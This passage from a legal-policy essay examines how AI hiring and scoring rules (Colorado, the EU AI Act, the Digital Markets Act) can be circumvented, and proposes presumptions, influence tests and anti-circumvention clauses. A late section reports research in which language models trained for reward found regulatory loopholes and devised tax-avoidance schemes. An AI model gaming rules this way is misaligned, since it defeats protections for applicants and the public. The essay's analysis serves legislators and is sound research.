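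The AI Act's influence test has little effect on hiring tools. It matters mostly for systems that handle documents without evaluating anyone, and even for those the Commission looks mainly at the type of task. This makes the act the hardest of the three to avoid by changing what a screen shows. Much of the strength of Europe's best-known influence test therefore comes from a rule about how systems process data.

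### The deployer's own account

A vendor that can't avoid a rule by changing its system's output can still try to describe the system's use differently. In Colorado, the deployer is best placed to do this. For example, an employer that sorts 1,000 applicants by score could adopt a policy that recruiters must "consider each application holistically" and conclude that the score is only background information. If the recruiters actually stop after the first 200, the policy is a sham, but rejected applicants don't see the policy or how the recruiters work. The employer also decides whether to send the notice that would tell applicants about the software.

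The act requires deployers to keep records showing compliance for at least three years, but it defines a deployer as a business that uses a covered system. An employer that considers its system uncovered will therefore see no reason to keep records that might prove it wrong. The attorney general could still ask for emails and data on who got an interview, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem.

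The penalties give employers little reason to be cautious. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a business notice and 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that honestly misjudges how much its AI influences a decision could wait until it hears from the state to start sending the required notices. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

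A vendor can also use its contract to limit its documentation duties in Colorado. Those duties apply to a developer that markets, configures or contracts its system for influencing consequential decisions. They also apply when a developer learns that customers are using a covered system for such decisions, but only if that use fits the system's intended and contracted purpose. A vendor whose contract allows only summarizing may therefore owe customers no documentation, even after learning that they reject applicants based on its summaries. The customers remain responsible for their decisions under discrimination law, but have less information about the software than the act was meant to give them.

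The AI Act closes part of this gap, because a customer that uses a system beyond the provider's intended purpose can take over the provider's duties. A small employer that starts using an exempt CV database to reject applicants might take on those duties without realizing it. The Commission insists on consistent documents, which makes it harder for a vendor to exploit this transfer of duties, because sales staff who promise "better shortlists" contradict a manual that describes a filing system.

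Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit-scoring agency relies on its customers to tell it how they use its scores. A bank that wants to keep buying scores without complications could tell the agency that its staff weigh many factors, and the agency would have little reason to check. In OQ's case, the court in Wiesbaden made its own finding about how banks use low scores. Without such a finding, a claimant would need lending records from a bank that may not be a party to the case.

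## Making a function-based AI rule workable

An employer that decides for itself whether its software influences hiring is much like a taxpayer who fills in a return but doesn't have to submit it to anyone. Substance tests work in tax partly because of the institutions around them, so a law that copied only the tests would probably achieve little.

### What carries over from tax

Taxpayers file returns every year, whether or not they are under suspicion. Auditors examine some of the returns, and specialist judges hear many of the disputes. When a tax avoidance scheme fails, the authority works out the tax due on the ordinary transaction and bills the taxpayer for it.

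AI providers and employers often decide for themselves whether a rule covers them and file nothing, so an authority has no returns to select for review. A tax authority knows that it is the one losing money, whereas a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. A tax authority can also bill for unpaid tax, but making an employer pay $20,000 for wrongly skipping a $20,000 audit doesn't get anyone an interview. An authority could order the audit late, but the auditor would need the old scores and decisions. A duty to keep them therefore has to apply to every employer that uses software to assess applicants, including those that consider themselves exempt.

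The reasoning in tax cases transfers better. A judge can read an exemption in light of its purpose, treat a scoring program and a lookup program as one system, and use a company's emails as evidence of what it wanted. AI is easier to judge in one respect, because a tax judge can't rerun a merger and has to imagine what the company would have done without its scheme, while an AI authority can run the old and new versions of a program on the same applicants, or hide the output from some recruiters and see what they do.

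### An open list with a catch-all

The simplest way to fix a rule based on output format is to end its list of outputs with a general phrase, as Colorado does. The authority then has to prove that a new kind of output fits the phrase, and judges often read such a phrase as covering only things similar to the items before it. A law that lists "scores, rankings, recommendations and other outputs" might not cover a warmly worded summary unless legislators add that the examples don't limit the general words.

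A broad phrase also covers much ordinary software, so legislators usually limit it to outputs with a certain degree of influence. Vendors then have a reason to argue over the degree, because the word chosen for it can matter more than the whole list. Yew and colleagues point out that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that apply only if the AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. An employer that gave an AI score and an interview 40% of the weight each could say that neither was controlling.

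### A presumption of coverage

A law could instead presume that it covers any person-specific output that a decision-maker could see before deciding. An output is person-specific if the software produces it from one person's data and it can differ between people. The authority would have to prove only that such an output existed and when recruiters could see it, which the software's logs should record. The employer would then have to prove that the output made no material difference to the decision. This division is sensible because the employer has the hiring records.

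The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) uses a presumption of this kind. It imposes duties on very large online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A company is presumed to be one if, among other conditions, its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company above the thresholds can argue that it isn't a gateway between businesses and customers, and the European Commission can designate one below them after an investigation. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the act, companies have tried to rebut the presumption 15 times. The Commission accepted seven of these rebuttals outright, rejected three and investigated five further. It accepted those for Gmail and Outlook.com, among others. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, challenged the burden of proof and lost in July 2024,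 but has appealed.

The presumption costs more to administer in hiring, because there are only seven gatekeepers but many employers. If 10,000 employers in a state used covered software and one in ten filed a rebuttal that took ten hours to read, the authority would need five or six full-time staff for that alone, whereas Colorado budgeted for two-fifths of one. A state could instead let employers keep their rebuttals on file, and have the authority read them only after a complaint or in a random check. It would also have to exclude trivial outputs, such as the interview time that a calendar program shows beside each name.

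Employers could get around the presumption in two ways. A recruiter could record a provisional "no" before opening the score and change it afterwards, which legislators can prevent by counting only the final decision. A vendor could also train a model on past hires and give recruiters a checklist drawn from it, such as "prefer people with no more than two jobs in five years". This is harder to prevent, because recruiters would apply the checklist by hand and the software would never produce an output about any particular person. A law that covered such checklists would be difficult to confine to AI, because employers used checklists long before AI.

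### Measured influence

The measured influence of an output is the change in decisions when somebody randomly withholds it. For a flag on promising applicants, it is

P(shortlisted | flagged, flag shown) − P(shortlisted | flagged, flag hidden).

Suppose software flags 400 applicants. Recruiters see the flag for a random half of them and review the other half's files without it. They shortlist 120 of the first 200, or 60%, and 70 of the second 200, or 35%. Because the split was random, the two groups should be about equally strong, so the flag is the most likely reason for the gap. The estimated effect is 25 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 15 to 35 points.

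An inspector with ordinary hiring records sees only what happened when the flags were visible. The table shows why that isn't enough.

| Employer | Flagged applicants shortlisted, flag shown | Flagged applicants shortlisted, flag hidden | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| C | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

Employers B and C have the same records, with recruiters agreeing with the software nine times out of ten. At C the flag more than doubles an applicant's chances, while at B it has no effect. B's software might flag licensed nurses for a nursing job, whom any recruiter would have picked anyway. A vendor that trained its model on the same recruiters' past choices would get a high agreement rate even if nobody looked at the flags. Employer A has the lowest agreement rate of the three, yet its software has a substantial effect. The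 finding in the SCHUFA case that banks almost always refuse people with low scores is also evidence of agreement, although a bank that knows little else about an applicant probably does follow the score.

The test's results can be biased in several ways. If recruiters have a fixed number of places and see flags on only half of the promising applicants, they may fill the places with those applicants. That lowers the others' chances, so the gap between the two groups overstates the effect of the flags. An employer can avoid this by hiding the flags for entire vacancies, but it then needs many vacancies. Recruiters who have used the flags for a year may also have learned which applicants the software tends to flag and keep choosing similar people without it, which makes the effect look too small. An employer that wants a low figure could also tell its staff to use their own judgment during the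 month of the test. Staff would find this harder to keep up if the output were permanently hidden for a small random share of vacancies.

Small employers have too few applicants to measure the software's influence usefully. With 20 flagged applicants in each group and the same percentages, the uncertainty range runs from about −5 to 55 percentage points. No employer can measure influence before using the software, so a vendor can't rely on that measurement to determine its duties on the day of the first sale. In medicine, hiding an alarm to measure its influence might also cause deaths.

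A tool can influence decisions without improving them. Researchers in the Dane County bail trial withheld a risk tool's results at random in much this way, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions* reports that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. An output that moved decisions by 25 points could be making them better, making them worse or only changing who benefits, so a large figure is a reason to audit the tool and find out which.

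### Safe harbours for outputs with little effect

Measured influence is more useful for rebutting a presumption that the law covers a system than for establishing that it does. The law could include a safe harbour, a clause that protects anyone who meets a stated condition, for employers or vendors who prove a measured influence of less than five points.

Showing that an effect is small takes a lot of data. Suppose recruiters shortlist 35% of flagged applicants whether or not they see the flag. Even if the test showed no difference at all, the employer would need about 700 flagged applicants in each group to keep the uncertainty range below five points. If the software flags one applicant in five, getting those 1,400 flagged applicants takes 7,000 applicants in total. To have a four-in-five chance of passing, the employer would need about twice as many. A vendor could pool its customers'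 data, but the average would then hide a customer that follows every flag.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different groups. Suppose that showing a score raises the shortlisting rate for men from 35% to 45% and lowers it for women from 35% to 25%. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall rate stays at 35%, as it must when the number of places is fixed. The test would therefore have to report results for each group, which requires still more data. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that such tools have so far changed judges' rulings before trial and at sentencing only modestly, if at all. A bail tool might therefore qualify on its average effect, even though Albright's Kentucky study found a substantial effect for defendants near the line between two risk levels. A safe harbour should require results for borderline cases, since an output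 is most likely to change those.

Vendors could also run the test repeatedly and submit the best result. If a tool's true effect is exactly five points, a single test has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing it, but 20 tests have about a 40% chance of clearing it at least once. Drug regulators deal with a similar problem by having companies register trials in advance, and an AI authority could do the same.

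### An anti-circumvention clause

Legislators can also prohibit circumvention itself, as Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act does. Its first paragraph prohibits a company from splitting up its services to stay under the gatekeeper thresholds, and a company that does so can still be designated as a gatekeeper. The fourth paragraph prohibits a gatekeeper from "any behaviour that undermines effective compliance" with its duties, whether the behaviour is contractual, commercial or technical, or consists of interface design, and doesn't mention motive.

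Most discussion concerns the fourth paragraph, which binds only companies the act already covers. An AI provider that turns a score into a summary is trying to stay outside the law, so the first paragraph is the closer model. An AI version would need to be broader, because splitting a service is only one way to avoid the law. It could provide that changing the form of an output, or dividing a system into parts, doesn't take a system outside the law if decisions stay substantially the same. The Commission can also demand information from a company it merely suspects of splitting its services, and an AI authority would need that power even more.

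Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, propose three steps for applying the clause. The authority identifies the market effect the original duty was meant to achieve or prevent, examines the effect of the suspicious practice, and compares the two. Their main example is the act's rule that platforms can't stop businesses, such as hotels, from selling more cheaply elsewhere. If a platform moves a hotel down its search results for charging less on its own website, the result is much the same as under the banned contract, so Franck and Peitz call this circumvention. They don't consider it circumvention if a platform switches to earning money from advertising, because that doesn't discourage sales elsewhere. If the platform undercuts the hotel's price, the answer depends on how much competition the hotel's own website provides.

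The same steps work for New York City's bias audit, which is meant to reveal whether a tool's choices disadvantage a sex, race or ethnic group. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, an employer that replaced the score with five flags would interview about 191 of the same 200 people. The differences between groups would be almost unchanged, so the audit would still be needed. An employer that removed the model and had recruiters read plain CVs would not be circumventing the law, even if it did so only to avoid paying for an audit.

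The middle of the range is less clear. Two shortlists of 200 drawn at random would share about 40 names, so an overlap of 120 is more than chance would produce but falls short of equivalence. Franck and Peitz accept that equivalence is ultimately a value judgement that depends on how broadly one reads the clause. They also think the clause can't easily cover a complete change of business model.

The authority has to prove circumvention, and punishing it raises a problem of fairness, because EU law requires that people can tell from a rule's wording, as interpreted by the courts, what conduct is punishable. Franck and Peitz argue that fines are possible because legislators expressly extended the duties to cover circumvention, but they concede that this requirement will limit fines in some cases. In unclear cases, an AI authority could first order a provider to comply and fine it only if it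 disobeys. Article 13 lets the Commission specify what a gatekeeper must do, but doesn't require it to do so before imposing a fine.

Resources are a larger obstacle than the wording. Gatekeepers report every year on how they comply, and the European Commission can inspect their algorithms and fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. Even so, some respondents to the Commission's review complained that compliance was formalistic and enforcement was slow. Meta's duty to get consent before combining people's data applied from March 2024. The Commission found a breach in April 2025, which Meta is contesting, and users received a new choice at the end of January 2026. An authority responsible for thousands of employers couldn't give each one that much attention.

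### Registers and advance rulings

A register of AI systems can give the authority a list of claims to check, somewhat as annual tax returns do. The EU's register misses providers that consider their systems outside the listed uses. A broader one would include every product that vendors sell for hiring, with a description of what the user sees and the reason for any claimed exemption. Vendors would not have to prove their claims at that stage, and filling in the form would take them a few hours.

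Some vendors would leave their products off the register, or describe a ranking tool as a filing system. Tax authorities catch similar omissions by comparing what employers report paying with what workers report earning. An AI authority could require employers to name, in each job advertisement, the software that handles applications. A product that appeared in hundreds of advertisements but not in the register would be easy to find, and applicants would learn that software was involved.

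Advance rulings would help vendors that want certainty. The vendor would have to prove the facts, and the authority would need expert staff to decide. Experience with the Digital Markets Act suggests that few companies might ask. A gatekeeper can request a decision specifying how it should comply with certain duties, but according to the European Commission, none has done so, despite criticism that the duties are unclear. Companies may not want the attention, since the Commission consults the public on the measures and publishes its decision. A vendor that thinks it is probably exempt may also not want to risk a ruling that it isn't. More vendors might ask if doing so protected them from penalties for the period before the ruling.

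A ruling on software also becomes outdated faster than one on a merger, because the vendor may change the model every month and a customer can change the threshold within seconds. The ruling would have to list the changes that end it, such as a new field on the screen or a new source of data about applicants.

### Regulating by function

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators target AI systems by their function and consequences, and use technical features only as a last resort. Their argument is convincing for software built for one task. Tools that screen applicants, borrowers and tenants all help people make decisions, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and accountability. An examiner can also define the task, limit the inputs and repeat the test.

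General-purpose models are more difficult. Their makers can't foresee every use, and customers change how a model behaves through prompts and further training. If a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best 20, the chatbot becomes hiring software only at that moment. A rule about the model itself would miss this use, which supports the recommendation. But the employer may be the only party that knows about the use, so the duties and record-keeping would have to fall on the employer.

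A legislator could follow the recommendation and still exempt systems based on their output format. Wang and colleagues mostly use "function" to mean what a system is used for, such as hiring or lending. Colorado's act and the EU's AI Act already start from use, then exempt some systems because they only produce summaries or only do minor tasks. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that covering too much or too little is, strictly speaking, a problem with rules as opposed to standards, so a rigid rule about uses would have it too.

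### Whether AI makes loopholes cheap

If AI models can find loopholes quickly, rules based on wording will become ineffective sooner. Much of the evidence for this comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes had been discovered and later closed, and removed the fixes. They gave a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text of each rule and a points system, and trained it to score as many points as possible, without telling it to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the results of each plan. Whenever a plan exploited a gap, the researchers' system banned it and continued training. On average, the plans matched 61.25% of the historical fixes.

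The same model matched 53.75% without any training when sampled as many times, so most of the ability was there at the start, perhaps partly because the model had read about these loopholes, which were all public. In 20 fictional settings with planted loopholes, sampling without training found 60.60% and training in those settings found 52.10%, although a model trained on the real rules did better than either at its best point. The matching was also generous in places, and counted one paragraph about cheap air travel as a match for nine of ten fixes. Liu and colleagues found that the matching model agreed with human judgement on 93 of 100 pairs, but they accept that it may give broad plans too much credit.

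Their result on repairs is more relevant to AI law. In five settings they continued for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept appearing after the scores had levelled off. Many of the bans described the wording of a plan without closing the underlying gap, so the model got around them by rephrasing the plan. This resembles Weisbach's account of how tax codes grow. But the system could only add bans, whereas a legislature can replace a bad test, as Congress did with the colour test for sugar. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not an estimate of real damage. They did not test closed frontier models, which would probably do better.

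*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 36 known American tax schemes. The models received the relevant law, the client's situation and the goal, and a tax expert graded their plans. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working plan in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 in seven. One of o1-preview's plans appeared to be new. It put two offsetting bets in a shared trust fund and made the client the largest participant when the losing bet was sold and a smaller one when the winning bet was sold.

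Both models date from 2024, so current ones can presumably do much more. But checking the plans was a bottleneck. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered each scheme so that it would certainly fail, OpenAI's o3 still called 12 of the 36 viable, and Claude 4 called 20 viable. A firm that relied on such advice would sometimes have bought a plan that didn't work.

Replacing a score with a flag is a workaround people can think of without AI. Using AI to search for loopholes matters more for complicated rules, where a plan has to fit several definitions at once, and for small firms that can't afford a specialist. It also helps the people who write the rules. Liu and colleagues suggest testing a rule this way before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 schemes with researchers at the US tax authority but published only five. Fratrič,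 Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translate tax law into a formal language so that a planning program can search it for profitable sequences of steps. A list of output formats would be easy to translate this way, unlike a phrase such as "materially influence". Before passing an exemption for summaries, a legislature could at least ask a model to design products that fit it and still pick the same 200 applicants.

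### Keeping some lines based on format

A vendor always knows whether its screen shows a score, but under a pure influence test it might learn its duties only after a dispute. Clear lines also suit an authority that can spare only half an employee, and they make penalties fairer, since nobody can claim not to have known that the system showed a score.

Cheap AI-drafted legal arguments strengthen the case for specific tests. A broad standard gives a model more to argue about, although people usually cite AI loophole-finding as a reason to prefer broad standards. If it costs a few dollars to draft a plausible memo on why a ranking doesn't "materially influence" hiring, every employer can have one, and an authority has to answer each on its facts. Employers have much less room to argue about whether a list is in order of score.

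Format can also be the right basis for deciding which duties apply. The FDA tests outlines on a scan differently from percentages because the two can go wrong in different ways. Since a recommendation seems to influence people more than a flag that implies the same action, a law could reasonably set stricter requirements for software that recommends actions.

These arguments support some format lines more than others. A line that brings systems into the law, such as "any tool that scores applicants is covered", does little harm when a vendor avoids it, provided that a presumption or an influence test still applies to whatever the vendor sells instead. Its main drawback is that it covers scores nobody uses, but a safe harbour can exempt those. Wang and colleagues set conditions for technical criteria, with nuclear safety as an example, that are too strict for a line that only adds coverage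 when another test also applies.

Exemptions need more caution, because developers can design systems to fit them. Legislators can safely exempt a function if software that does nothing else would be useless for choosing between people. Correcting spelling is such a function, and Colorado exempts spell-checkers by name. But a spell-checker could also show the number of mistakes beside each applicant's name, and a recruiter could sort applicants by that number.
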